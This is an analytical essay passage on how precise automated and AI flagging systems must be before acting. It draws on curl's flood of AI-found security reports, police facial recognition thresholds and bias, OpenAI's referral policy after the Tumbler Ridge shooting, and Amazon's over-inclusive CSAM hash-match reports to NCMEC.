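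When some correct reports are duplicates, the time spent per new finding is *h*/(*pu*), where *u* is the share of correct reports that describe a problem the receiver doesn't yet know about. Suppose 80% of reports are correct and half of those are duplicates. Each new finding then takes 5 to 20 hours at Robinson's rate, the same as if precision were 40% and there were no duplicates. The actual time may be lower, since a maintainer who recognises a duplicate can stop there, but duplicates are hard to recognise when two AI systems describe the same fault in different words.

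New kernel documentation tells people to report bugs found with AI publicly, to the maintainers of the affected code. Torvalds argues that such bugs are not secret. Duplicate reports support this argument, because if two strangers can find the same flaw with ordinary tools, so can an attacker. The documentation also requires concise reports with a reproducer that the sender has tested, which moves some of the checking back to the sender.

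### How false reports delay real ones

False reports can delay real ones for weeks. Suppose a team can check ten reports a week and receives twelve. The backlog grows by two a week and reaches 52 after half a year. A new report then waits more than five weeks, whether it is real or not, because nobody can tell before checking it. If senders held back three false reports a week, nine would arrive and the backlog would shrink by one a week, so it would take a year to clear.

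Delays also appear before a team reaches its limit, because reports arrive unevenly and some take much longer to check than others. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the average time from arrival to verdict is 1/(*c* − *a*) weeks, where *c* is the number of reports a team can check in a week and *a* is the average number that arrive. The model assumes random arrivals and widely varying checking times, which seems a fair description of security reports. If *c* is ten, the average time is half a week with eight arrivals a week, one week with nine and two weeks with nine and a half, so one extra report a fortnight can double the delay for a team that is nearly full.

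curl's queue has held up real vulnerabilities more than once. The team paused its assessments for a few days before the September release so that it could prepare the release properly. Stenberg's email of 5 September 2026 says the team already knew that some of the reports still in the queue were real, so users had to wait for a later release to get those fixes. A week later he had cleared the inbox and confirmed thirteen vulnerabilities, only for the next wave to arrive, as his email of 13 September 2026 recounts. In December the team put off 25 more findings from Anthropic's scanner, all rated low, until after the release.

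Sorting reports by severity helps with the worst flaws. On 15 September a researcher at Anthropic reported a memory error in curl that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. But only about half a dozen reports had been waiting two days earlier, and the team might have taken longer to notice this one among the ten a day that came in October.

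Sorting reports by the sender's own rating is also difficult. Under the bounty, Stenberg said, people labelled every report critical because critical flaws paid best. He now writes that it is basically unheard of for a researcher to understate a problem. Maintainers therefore learn little from a "high" rating, but a "low" one is quite reliable, so curl can let senders file reports they rate low in public without much risk.

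Checking reports faster may only move the backlog to a later stage. The CNCF describes projects that are completely stuck deciding which reports matter. Kubernetes, which has a more developed process, is starting to get stuck at the next stage, writing and releasing fixes. A deployer that sends only correct reports can still overwhelm a project at that stage.

### Whether people stop taking alarms seriously

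Alarm fatigue is the tendency to ignore alarms, or answer them slowly, after too many have been false or unimportant. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered a share of the alarms roughly equal to the share that were true. The other 10% answered nearly all of the alarms or nearly none.

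Matching, or answering alarms at the same rate as they prove true, works badly, though it looks reasonable. When a quarter of alarms are true and a person answers a random quarter of them, that person misses three in four real emergencies. When 75% of alarms are true, answering a random 75% of them is the right choice only 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% for answering every alarm.

Repeated reports seem to matter as well as false ones. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians whose software reminded them about recommended care. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during a patient's visit. It fell by a further 10% for every five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that were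 repeats. This was an observational study, and patients who trigger many reminders differ from other patients. The reminders were also not necessarily wrong, so the result is more relevant to the kernel's duplicate reports than to curl's fabricated ones.

Evidence from air traffic control points the other way. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined 495 warnings from five American control centres that two aircraft might come too close. Nearly half were false, but the researchers found little sign that controllers had learned to ignore the true ones, probably because controllers already have the aircraft on screen and can check a warning at a glance. If so, fatigue depends on how much work it takes to check an alarm as well as on how often alarms are false. Security reports are often false and take a lot of work to check.

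None of these people could study an alarm as a maintainer can study a report, so the percentages don't apply directly to maintainers. But in his slides Stenberg mentions the burnout that comes from saying "This isn't real" many times a day, and he now aims to reject more claimed vulnerabilities on the grounds that they hurt no actual users. That may be good judgement, since many of the AI-found flaws need combinations of settings that nobody uses, but fatigue would look much the same from outside. curl publishes both accepted and rejected reports, so a researcher could re-examine rejections from busy and quiet weeks to see whether more real flaws were missed in the busy ones.

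### What the receivers get in return

Each finding takes much less work if ordinary bugs count as findings. About 15% of curl's reports were real vulnerabilities and another 43% were ordinary bugs, so about 58% identified a real problem. At Robinson's rate, that means 3 to 14 hours per real problem instead of 13 to 53. Most reports to curl now lead to some improvement, and Stenberg says that fabricated ones have practically disappeared since the spring. He refuses to ignore a report just because an AI helped to write it, since that would leave real vulnerabilities in place.

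Maintainers can also welcome findings with low precision if they can choose when to review them. In October 2025 the curl team finished reviewing 809 possible problems that ZeroPath and AISLE had found with AI tools. According to Stenberg's email of 17 October 2025, about 15% were real, which comes to around 120 fixes. The old bounty had roughly the same precision, but this time the team didn't have to treat each item as a possible emergency, and it chose to keep working with both companies. By May 2026 such tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes.

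A commenter from HAProxy, a widely used program for distributing web traffic, wrote under *High-Quality Chaos* that the project was fixing minor bugs, some more than ten years old, before attackers could combine them with something new. The commenter expected this to save time later, with fewer rushed releases and arguments about what counts as a vulnerability, and called the period interesting "even if quite exhausting". Stenberg is less sure that the work will run out, because projects keep adding flaws as they add features.

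Even when a report is worth checking, the people who check it get little of the benefit. Billions of devices run curl, and a team of about seven checks the reports. During the July closure, Stenberg promised to keep serving customers with paid support contracts, which gave companies that depend on curl a reason to buy one, but none did. He took this to mean that they weren't worried, but they may also have assumed that the maintainers would come back and work unpaid.

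## Setting the precision a system must reach before it acts

The curl team was glad to work through a list of possible problems of which about 15% were real. A bank that froze accounts at the same precision would lock out almost six honest customers for every fraudster. The precision a system needs depends on how much good a correct flag does, how much harm a wrong one does, and how much work it takes to tell them apart. The threshold can be calculated from these three quantities.

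### Deriving the threshold

Let *p* be the precision of the flags and *b* the benefit of acting on a true one. Let *h* be the harm of acting on a false one when nobody puts it right, and *c* the cost of checking and handling any flag, true or false. (Earlier formulas used *b* for the base rate, *h* for hours and *c* for a team's capacity.) An average flag brings a benefit of *pb* and a harm of (1 − *p*)*h*, and it costs *c* either way. Acting pays when

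*pb* > (1 − *p*)*h* + *c*,

which rearranges to

*p* > (*h* + *c*) / (*b* + *h*).

| Case | *b* | *h* | *c* | Lowest precision that pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report that the receiver checks before acting | 100 | 0 | 10 | 10% |
| Act that does some harm before anyone corrects it | 100 | 50 | 10 | 40% |
| Sanction without review | 100 | 900 | 10 | 91% |
| First case, as seen by a deployer that counts only its own gain and cost | 20 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5% |

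When someone checks a report before anything happens, a false one wastes only the time spent checking. A bank that wrongly holds a payment for a day does some harm before it notices the mistake. When no one reviews a sanction, a mistaken one does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, and *c* covers complaints and paperwork.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a general version of this rule and showed that the threshold depends on only one ratio. Here that ratio is the net loss from a wrong flag, *h* + *c*, divided by the net gain from a right one, *b* − *c*. A ratio of nine gives a threshold of 90%, and a ratio of 99 gives a threshold of 99%. High stakes alone therefore don't justify a high threshold. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, makes this point about criminal trials, where high stakes make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals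 worse.

A deployer has to measure all three amounts from the same starting point, which for Elkan is the situation before the decision. Otherwise it is easy to count something twice, for example by entering 100 as the benefit of catching a real case and then the same 100 again as the cost of missing it. In the second case in the table, that mistake would lower the threshold from 40% to 24%.

### What the deployer's own threshold leaves out

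Suppose a system sends 1,000 reports of the first kind at 5% precision. The deployer gains 20 units from each of the 50 correct reports and pays 0.5 for each report sent, so it ends up 500 units ahead. For everyone combined, including the deployer, the correct reports are worth 5,000 units and checking costs 10,000, a net loss of 5,000. Other people are therefore 5,500 units worse off. At any precision between 2.5% and 10%, the deployer gains while there is a loss overall, and the gap between those thresholds reflects the cost that the deployer has moved to others.

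Cheaper models widen the gap. If the deployer's cost per report falls from 0.5 to 0.05, its own threshold drops to 0.25%, but each report still takes the receivers as much time as before. Reporting may also increase suddenly. In the model of delegation by Huang and colleagues, a worker's gain grows in proportion to the amount of work handed to the AI, so the worker does best by delegating either everything or nothing, and a slight change in ability can switch which is better. If senders reason the same way, a small drop in the price of a scan could take them from sending nothing to sending everything they find.

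In Elkan's example, a bank counts only its own costs. It gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing an honest one, because the refusal annoys the customer. Approving an honest payment earns the bank 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses it the full amount. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud passes 3.8%. Among payments right at that threshold, about 25 are honest for each fraudulent one. If a refusal also costs an honest customer $180, perhaps because a rent payment fails, counting that cost raises the threshold to nearly 18%.

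### Judging the last flags added

Most systems give each item a score and flag those above a cut-off. Suppose a deployer gets 1,000 flags at 60% precision, then lowers the cut-off and gets 2,000 at 40%. Correct flags rise from 600 to 800, so only 200 of the 1,000 added flags are correct, a precision of 20%.

The threshold applies to the least certain flags a system acts on. In the second case in the table, the average precision of 40% just meets the threshold, but the first 1,000 flags are worth a net 30,000 units and the next 1,000 lose all of it. For the checked report, whose threshold is 10%, lowering the cut-off is the right decision because it raises the total from 50,000 to 60,000. A deployer that samples its flags to measure precision should therefore take a separate sample from those just above the cut-off.

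British police have weighed extra identifications against extra false alarms in live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) explains why the force kept its cut-off for a match at 55. Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, advised that lowering it to 51 would increase identifications by 1.7%, which was not necessarily worth a 0.23% rise in the proportion of false alarms.

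Comparing the added benefit with the added harm is right, but the two percentages probably refer to very different numbers of people. Essex Police doesn't state what the 0.23% is a share of. If it is a share of the people scanned who aren't on the watchlist, and 100 of every 100,000 people scanned are on it, lowering the cut-off would find about two more wanted people per 100,000 scanned and produce 230 more false alarms. Fewer than one in a hundred of the added alerts would be correct. Under those assumptions, Taylor's advice was, if anything, too mild.

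Marginal flags also become less accurate over time, even if the cut-off doesn't change. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models an AI system that generates candidate discoveries and a verifier that accepts or rejects them. The share of wrong items among new acceptances stays below *f* if the verifier's false positive rate stays below *rMf* / (*U*(1 − *f*)). Here *r* is the share of valid candidates that the verifier accepts, *M* is the share of candidates that are valid and new, and *U* is the share that are invalid.

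As the easy discoveries run out, the share of candidates that are new and valid (*M*) shrinks, and the permitted false positive rate shrinks with it. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of valid candidates (*r*), half of all candidates are invalid (*U*), and at most a fifth of new acceptances may be wrong. The verifier's false positive rate can then be up to 4.5% when a tenth of candidates are new and valid, but only 0.45% when a hundredth are. A bug-finding system that was precise enough on a project last year may no longer be, because the project has fixed the bugs the system found.

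### When receivers are already busy

The cost of checking a report includes the delay to others in the queue. In the standard queue model, where a team can check *k* reports a week and receives *a*, one more report adds a total of *a*/(*k* − *a*)² weeks to the waiting times of the others. To turn this into a cost, suppose that 15% of the waiting reports are real and that each week's delay to a real one costs 5 units. The table applies this to the first case, where checking alone costs 10, for a team that can check ten reports a week.

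| Reports arriving a week | Delay caused to other reports, in weeks | *c* including delay | Lowest precision that pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 10.2 | 10% |
| 8 | 2 | 11.5 | 12% |
| 9 | 9 | 16.8 | 17% |
| 9.5 | 38 | 38.5 | 39% |

The 15% and the 5 units are assumptions, but any plausible values produce the same steep rise near capacity. A sender can't see how busy the receiver is, so it has to ask.

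When a team constantly has more reports than it can check, each extra report it checks displaces another. Sending a report then helps only if it is more likely to be right than the one it displaces. In a queue like curl's in the spring of 2026, where about 15% of reports were real vulnerabilities, a report with a 12% chance of being right would do net harm. The same report would be worth sending to a team with time to spare.

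The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) advises forces and vendors not to focus too closely on catching as many watchlisted people as possible, because this may produce too many false alerts to manage.

### One cut-off and several groups

A system can meet a precision requirement overall but fall far short of it for one group. Suppose a system examines 100,000 people in each of two groups, with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate in both. In the first group, one person in 50 is a real case, so the system flags 1,800 people correctly and 980 wrongly, a precision of 65%. In the second, one in 500 is a real case, so it flags 180 correctly and 998 wrongly, a precision of 15%. Combined precision is 50%. If the system must reach 40% precision before it acts, it passes overall, but most people flagged in the second group are innocent, and the system should not act on those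 flags.

Precision depends on the base rate. If a system has the same recall and false positive rate in two groups, its precision will be lower in the group with the lower base rate, unless it makes no false flags at all. A stricter cut-off for that group would raise its precision, but the system would then miss more of the group's real cases and treat people with the same score differently, which may be unlawful if the groups are ethnic. For a sanction, precision within each group seems to matter most, because it is the chance that a sanctioned member of the group deserved it. When a deployer can't reach the required precision in one group without discriminating, it can have a person review every flag.

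False positive rates can also differ between groups. Police in Britain can compare a picture of a suspect with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), Britain's measurement institute, tested the matching software for the Home Office. Quinn, in *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias*, reports false positive rates of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. At those rates, 10,000 searches for people who aren't in the database would produce about 4 false matches if everyone searched for were white and 550 if everyone were Black.

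According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs knew of the bias by September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the cut-off for a possible match, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that gave a possible match from 56% to 14%. It reversed the decision the following month after forces complained about losing leads.

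Under the stricter cut-off, 42 of every hundred searches no longer produced a match. How much the police lost depends on how many of those matches were correct. If nearly all of them were wrong, the change saved officers a good deal of wasted work. Wilding and Boffey quote police documents on the loss of "operational effectiveness" but don't report how many correct leads were lost, which could have settled the argument.

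A strict enough cut-off can make a difference between groups disappear from a test, but that does not show the system treats the groups alike. ID Tech describes tests of NeoFace, NEC's face-matching system. At a cut-off of 0.58 or lower, Black people were significantly more likely to get a false match. At 0.62 there was only one false match, and at 0.64 there were none, so no difference between groups could appear.

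Small counts make operational figures hard to interpret too. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten false alerts in a year of live facial recognition by London's Metropolitan Police involved Black people. The force said that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. The 95% Wilson interval for eight out of ten runs from 49% to 94%, so the imbalance is not significant only if roughly half or more of the people the cameras scanned were Black.

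To work out precision by group, a force also needs to know the demographic makeup of its watchlist. Essex Police doesn't routinely collect that information, because it chooses people for the list on the basis of crime data and intelligence alone. It reviewed the outcomes of past deployments and found no sign of disparity after an alert. That is useful evidence, but the force would have to keep collecting it to notice a change.

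### Thresholds that organisations have adopted

Google has published a precision standard for each kind of act. Its engineers use static analysis, software that looks for faults in code without running it. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer took no positive action after seeing it, even if the warning was technically correct.

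The standard came out of earlier failures. During a company-wide bug-fixing week in 2009, Google's engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 44% of them, but fixed only 16%. A later version posted warnings as comments during code review, when a colleague reads a change before it is added to the codebase. Google dropped it in 2011, partly because effective false positives had made developers lose confidence in it.

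By 2018, a check that could stop a program from building had to have no effective false positives. Before switching one on, the team ran it over the whole codebase and fixed every problem it found. Checks that commented during code review had to have an effective false positive rate below 10%. Developers could click "Not useful" on a comment, and the team disabled any tool whose ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks went above 10%. Developers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times, a ratio of roughly 5%.

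Google therefore required about 90% precision for a comment that a developer could ignore, although the formula gave a threshold of 10% for a checked report. One explanation is that many of these comments are about minor matters such as style. If a correct comment is worth 12 units instead of 100 and takes 10 units to read and deal with, the threshold is 83%. Trust also matters, because a developer who gives up on one noisy tool may stop reading comments from the other 145. Google pays both the people who write the tools and the people who read the warnings, so it has a reason to count the full cost.

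According to College of Policing guidance, live facial recognition should usually give a false alert for no more than one in 1,000 people scanned. This limits the false positive rate, which is what matters to an innocent passer-by, but an officer looking at an alert needs to know the system's precision, the share of its alerts that are correct.

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) credits the technology with 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025. The force scanned more than three million faces in that year and had about ten false alerts. If each arrest followed one correct alert, precision was about 99%. At the limit in the guidance, the same scans would have produced about 3,000 false alerts, and about one alert in four would have been correct.

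A force can also meet the limit easily and make no arrests. Railway police in London spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces, and the technology produced one false match and no arrests (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*). A trial in Croydon, in south London, also had one false alert, among 470,000 people scanned. But the Metropolitan Police chose Croydon for its high crime rate, and that trial did lead to arrests (Biometric Update, *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*). The two false alert rates are almost the same, so the limit in the guidance doesn't distinguish between these deployments.

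The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) sets out the British government's plans for a law on police facial recognition and an independent body with the power to enforce standards. Setting a minimum precision for each deployment would give that body a reason to question the rail trial, which the present limit doesn't do.

Courts have the oldest precision thresholds. In American civil cases the claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than not, a probability above 50%. Kaplow notes that some people loosely associate a stricter standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, with 75%, and uses 95% as an illustration of proof beyond reasonable doubt. If checking costs are small, the formula gives 50% when the harm of a wrong verdict equals the benefit of a right one, 75% when the harm is three times the benefit, and 95% when it is nineteen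 times the benefit.

Kaplow thinks courts have given little justification for these numbers, and argues that a standard should depend on the benefits and harms of each outcome. A regulator may sensibly approve a drug that helps fewer than half of patients if it helps those patients a lot and its side effects are mild. A formula like the one above works best for this kind of decision, about what to allow in future.

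Setting a threshold for sanctions is harder because people react to them in advance. A lower threshold deters more wrongdoing but also discourages innocent people from doing anything that might look suspicious. A higher threshold can even increase the number of innocent people punished, if weaker deterrence leads to more offences and therefore more investigations. Security reports don't have this problem because bugs don't respond to the threshold, but account closures punish past conduct as well as preventing further abuse, so the formula is only a starting point for them.

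### Missed cases

A strict threshold also harms people when real threats go unreported. In February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, most of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had detected the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June and closed it after a human review, but did not tell the police. It told Canada's AI minister in a letter that it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its condition for a referral. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he was "deeply sorry", the German broadcaster DW reports. By the end of February, OpenAI said that under its changed rules it would now refer such messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026).

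The formula already accounts for missed cases, because the benefit of a true flag is the harm that acting on it prevents. Suppose a police visit to an innocent person does 50 units of harm, any visit costs 10, and a visit that prevents several deaths is worth 10,000. The threshold is 0.6%, or about one true flag in 170. If only one visit in ten to a real attacker would prevent the attack, the threshold rises to 5.7%. Even that seems well below what most people would call "credible and imminent", so the families have a strong argument that OpenAI's condition was too strict.

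But we can't tell from one missed case what a looser rule would have caught. To find out, OpenAI would have to count the accounts it closed for similar messages whose owners went on to harm nobody. If one in 100 of the accounts closed for similar messages belonged to an attacker, OpenAI should have told the police about all of them. If it was one in 100,000, referring them all would have led to a huge number of pointless visits, and the police might have had no time left to deal properly with the attacker.

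Deployers can also set their thresholds too high when they lose little from a missed case and a false accusation brings complaints. In the second case in the table, the threshold is 40%. But if the deployer gains only 20 from a correct flag, spends only 0.5 on handling each flag, and expects complaints and lawsuits to cost it the full 50 for a wrong one, it will set its threshold at 72%.

Lowering the cut-off is not always a good way to catch more cases. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the Essex system correctly identified 50.7% of people on the watchlist at its cut-off of 55. Lowering the cut-off to 51 would add less than two percentage points, and the system would still miss nearly half. Both studies the force commissioned found that surroundings affect how well the system identifies people, so better camera positions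 might help more.

### Harms without a common unit and unreliable scores

Elkan points out that costs need not be money and that only their ratio matters, so a deployer can simply decide how many correct acts would justify one wrong one. Some people will object that nobody can put a wrongful accusation and an undetected theft on the same scale, but any threshold already implies such a comparison. The old legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer implies a threshold of about 91%, the same as for the unreviewed sanction in the table.

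People who disagree about the ratio will often still agree on whether a particular system should act. If one person puts the harm of a wrongful sanction at 300 and another at 3,000, their thresholds are 78% and 97%, and both would reject a system that is right 60% of the time.

The objection is stronger when the same people bear the harm repeatedly. The formula adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them, so it would allow a system that wrongly stops the same few people every week as long as enough others benefit. Some harms may also be too serious to impose without review, however much others benefit. For acts that cause such harms, high precision is necessary but not sufficient.

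A system's score is usually not a probability. The 55 used in Essex, for example, doesn't mean that 55% of alerts are correct. Elkan notes that some common classifiers give probabilities much too close to 0 or 1 but still rank items in roughly the right order. The remedy is to check samples of flags at several scores and set the cut-off where the share of correct ones reaches the required precision.

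Large language models may not supply a score at all. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested two models on whether a document supported each of 495 claims. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Jev, a much cheaper commercial model, scored about the same on the usual accuracy measure, at 73.8% and 73.3%. But if "unsupported" counts as a flag, the published counts imply that Jev made 206 flags, 74% of them correct, and Astra made 249, 68% of them correct. Astra caught 18 more unsupported claims but also flagged 25 more supported ones. Jev would meet a 70% precision threshold and Astra would not.

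OpenAI doesn't provide probabilities for Astra's answers, so a deployer can't set a confidence cut-off for it. Jev does provide them, but sending its least confident answers to Astra for a second opinion worked no better than sending the same number chosen at random. Do Rosario and Atef also found that choosing the cut-off on the same claims used to score the combined system made it look 1.7 percentage points more accurate than it was.

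Google's method avoids most of these problems because it needs no score from the system. The team checked each tool's track record among the people who received its warnings and switched off the tools that fell short. An AI deployer could do the same for each type of flag, such as memory errors or threats of violence.

### Ranges for each kind of act

A system with low precision can contribute to a serious decision if a human reviewer rejects its false flags. Suppose a system makes 1,000 flags and 400 are correct. A reviewer who rejects 95% of the false flags and 5% of the true ones passes on 410, of which 93% are correct. If the reviewer is tired and rejects only half of the false flags, precision after review is 56%, and the deployer can still truthfully say that a person looked at each flag.

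Reviewing a flag can itself harm the flagged person. Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime in London, is suing the Metropolitan Police after its cameras wrongly identified him. Officers did not arrest him, but he says they detained him for 30 minutes until he proved who he was, Wilding and Boffey report.

Reversing a wrongful sanction quickly lowers the harm it does. Suppose the sanction does 900 units of harm if it stands and 100 if someone reverses it quickly. If 70% of wrongly sanctioned people get a quick reversal, the average harm is 340, and the precision threshold falls from 91% to 80%. The deployer has to measure the actual share who get a quick reversal, because a right of appeal that few people use does little to reduce the average harm.

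The ranges below come from the formula with *b* set at 100, and no regulator or company has adopted them. The values of *h* and *c* are judgements that a deployer should replace with its own. Each range applies to the least certain flags that lead to the act, after any review, and to each affected group separately. When a true flag could save a life, *b* is far larger and the threshold is lower. Where the threshold is 99%, a deployer needs about 300 randomly chosen flags in a row without a mistake to show that its system meets it, and without that evidence it should not act without review.

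| Act | Can the deployer undo a mistake? | Review before it takes effect | *h* | *c* | Defensible precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert to the deployer's own staff | Yes | Staff check every alert | 0 | 2–10 | 2–10% |
| Report to a receiver with time to check | Yes, except for the time lost | Receiver checks | 0 | 10–20 | 10–20% |
| Report to a receiver near capacity | Yes, except for delays to other reports | Receiver checks, late | 0 | 30–50 | 30–50% |
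| Short hold on a payment or account | Mostly | None, but a person checks within a day or so | 50–200 | 10 | 40–70% |
| Public accusation | Partly, since a correction may not reach everyone | A person checks first | 150–400 | 10 | 64–82% |
| Account closure with an appeal that works | Mostly, after some loss | None | 300–900 | 10 | 78–91% |
| Sanction that is permanent or has no working appeal | No | None | 900–9,000 | 10 | 91–99% |

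## Sending reports and alerts to the police

In 2025 Amazon reported 1,098,047 suspected images and videos of child sexual abuse to the American clearing house that passes such reports to the police. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of them, a precision of 0.4%. Under the ranges above, reports to a busy receiver should have a precision of 30% to 50%. Those ranges assume ordinary benefits, but a report that rescues a child is valuable enough to justify many false ones. However, the police could not use even Amazon's true reports, because none gave a location or a suspect.

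The clearing house is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private non-profit organisation. Its CyberTipline takes reports from companies and the public. It received 21.3 million in 2025, all but about 170,000 of them from companies, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. NCMEC adds what information it can and passes each report to the police in the country it seems to concern. In the United States, reports usually go to one of the regional Internet Crimes Against Children task forces. NCMEC marked more than 53,000 of the 2025 reports, about one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger.

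### How a match to a known image can be wrong

Amazon described its reports as matches to known child sexual abuse material, which means that somebody had checked the reference list, but not necessarily the reports themselves. NCMEC, for example, keeps a list of 12.1 million hashes for companies to use, and its analysts look at each image or video at least three times before adding its hash.

Image scanners often use perceptual hashes, which, unlike the hashes in Anthropic's ledger, stay nearly the same when someone crops or compresses a picture. The scanner measures how far a new picture's hash is from each one on the list and flags a match if the distance is below a set limit. Raising the limit catches more altered copies, but also more pictures that have nothing to do with abuse.

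Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying that it "intentionally" uses "an over-inclusive threshold", which "yields a high percentage of false positives". Amazon's two statements are therefore compatible: every report was a match to a list of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and 99.6% of the matches were wrong.

The scanner's precision was so low because very few of the items it scanned were the kind it was meant to detect, not because it was especially inaccurate. Amazon scanned billions of items from the public web in 2025. If the total was two billion, the scanner wrongly flagged about one innocent item in 1,800, and the rate was lower if the total was higher.

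The loose limit made sense for its original purpose of cleaning the data Amazon uses to train AI models. Removing a million harmless pictures from a collection of billions does little harm, while leaving abuse images in does real harm. But Amazon then sent NCMEC everything it had removed, so the same loose limit determined what it reported, where false positives do more harm.

NCMEC could not tell true matches from false ones because the reports contained neither the picture nor its hash. With the hashes, it could have rerun the comparison with a stricter matching threshold. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* reports that NCMEC learned of the false positives only about a week before Bloomberg published the story in January 2026. By then the reports had been arriving for more than a year.

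In its defence, Amazon says it warned NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would not be actionable, since the data came from third parties, and set up a separate channel so that they would not dilute its better reports. This helped, because NCMEC could treat everything in the channel alike. But the channel carried 30,759 reports in 2024 and about 36 times as many in 2025, and the true ones were lost among them. In a letter of April 2026, Amazon (2026) says it has since retracted the false reports and given NCMEC web addresses for the confirmed material "where available". Some of the reports could therefore have been useful from the start if they had included those addresses, since NCMEC can ask a website to take an image down even when it has no suspect.

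The reports also misled the public. Amazon had ticked a box marked "Generative AI" on NCMEC's form. Companies use that box for anything from a computer-generated image to an old photograph in a training set. When NCMEC disclosed 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of 2025, *The New York Times* presented them as a flood of AI-generated abuse images, and a press release for a Senate bill cited the article. About 380,000 of the reports came from Amazon, and none of those involved AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, blames Amazon and also NCMEC, because NCMEC designs the form and had known for at least a year that companies used the box in different ways.

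Amazon now has people confirm each match before it sends a report. If that takes ten seconds an image, checking the whole 2025 batch would take about 3,050 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work for one person. That is a small expense for Amazon, but the work exposes reviewers to some real abuse images.

### False, unusable and repeated reports

A report can be false, it can be true but give the police nothing to act on, or it can repeat something they already have. These faults need different remedies, but companies' totals don't show any of them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) summarises a letter in which NCMEC described faults in the reporting of eight companies that together sent 81% of the reports it received in 2025.

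| Fault | Examples from NCMEC's complaints | What the sender can do |
|---|---|---|
| False | Amazon's mistaken matches; TikTok's reports of content unrelated to child exploitation | Have a person look before sending |
| True but not actionable | Only 4% of reports from the dating app Grindr gave a location; over 90% of those from X.AI, an AI company, first arrived with too little about the user | Add the user's details, location and messages |
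| Duplicate | One conversation split over several reports; the same viral picture reported again and again | Group related reports into one |
| True about the file but wrong about the person | Images sent from hacked accounts, with only the original owner's details | Look for signs of a break-in and report them |

NCMEC's statistics mostly capture the second fault. NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if it has enough information for the police to act on, and "informational" if it doesn't or if the image is already widespread. In 2025 it made more than 18.8 million referrals and marked more than 4.5 million reports as informational. (These add up to more than the 21.3 million received, so the categories or periods probably overlap.) A referral can still be false, because a company's report of a harmless family photograph looks complete if it includes a full name and address.

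Police feedback is a better guide, but the police give it on only some reports. They judged more than 80% of the Snapchat reports they gave feedback on to be inactionable. They may be more inclined to comment on bad reports than on good ones, so the share among all of Snapchat's reports could be lower. According to The Washington Times (2026), investigators closed 28% of Facebook reports and 36% of Instagram reports for lack of information. These figures appear to be for reports about trafficking and attempts to lure children.

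Repeated files are harder to judge. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies sent in 2025 were unique. But when two people upload the same video, the second report may point to a second offender, so the police may still need it. A report on someone who shares a picture in outrage after many others have done so is just as accurate but much less useful.

A report can be false, impossible to act on, or already known to the police, and these faults compound. Suppose 80% of a company's reports are true, the police can act on 60% of those, and half of those are new to them. Then 24% of the reports are true, usable and new, and a company that publishes only the 80% figure makes its reports look more than three times as useful as they are.

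When someone uses a hacked account to share an abuse image, the account's owner can be reported. The image is real, so a reviewer who looks only at the image will confirm the report, and the police will then investigate someone who had nothing to do with it. *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms* (Hughes, 2026) reports testimony from Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, that such reports led investigators to dead ends. Less careful investigators might have harmed the owners more. The owners may also have lost their accounts, as some users do after mistaken accusations of child exploitation.

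### Why companies send too much

American law requires an online company to report to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible once it has "actual knowledge" of an apparent offence. *Reporting requirements of providers*, a section of the U.S. Code, leaves the contents of the report to the company's "sole discretion", including whether to attach the image or give the user's location. A company with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000, or up to $1 million for a repeated failure. The section sets no penalty for sending false, empty or repeated reports.

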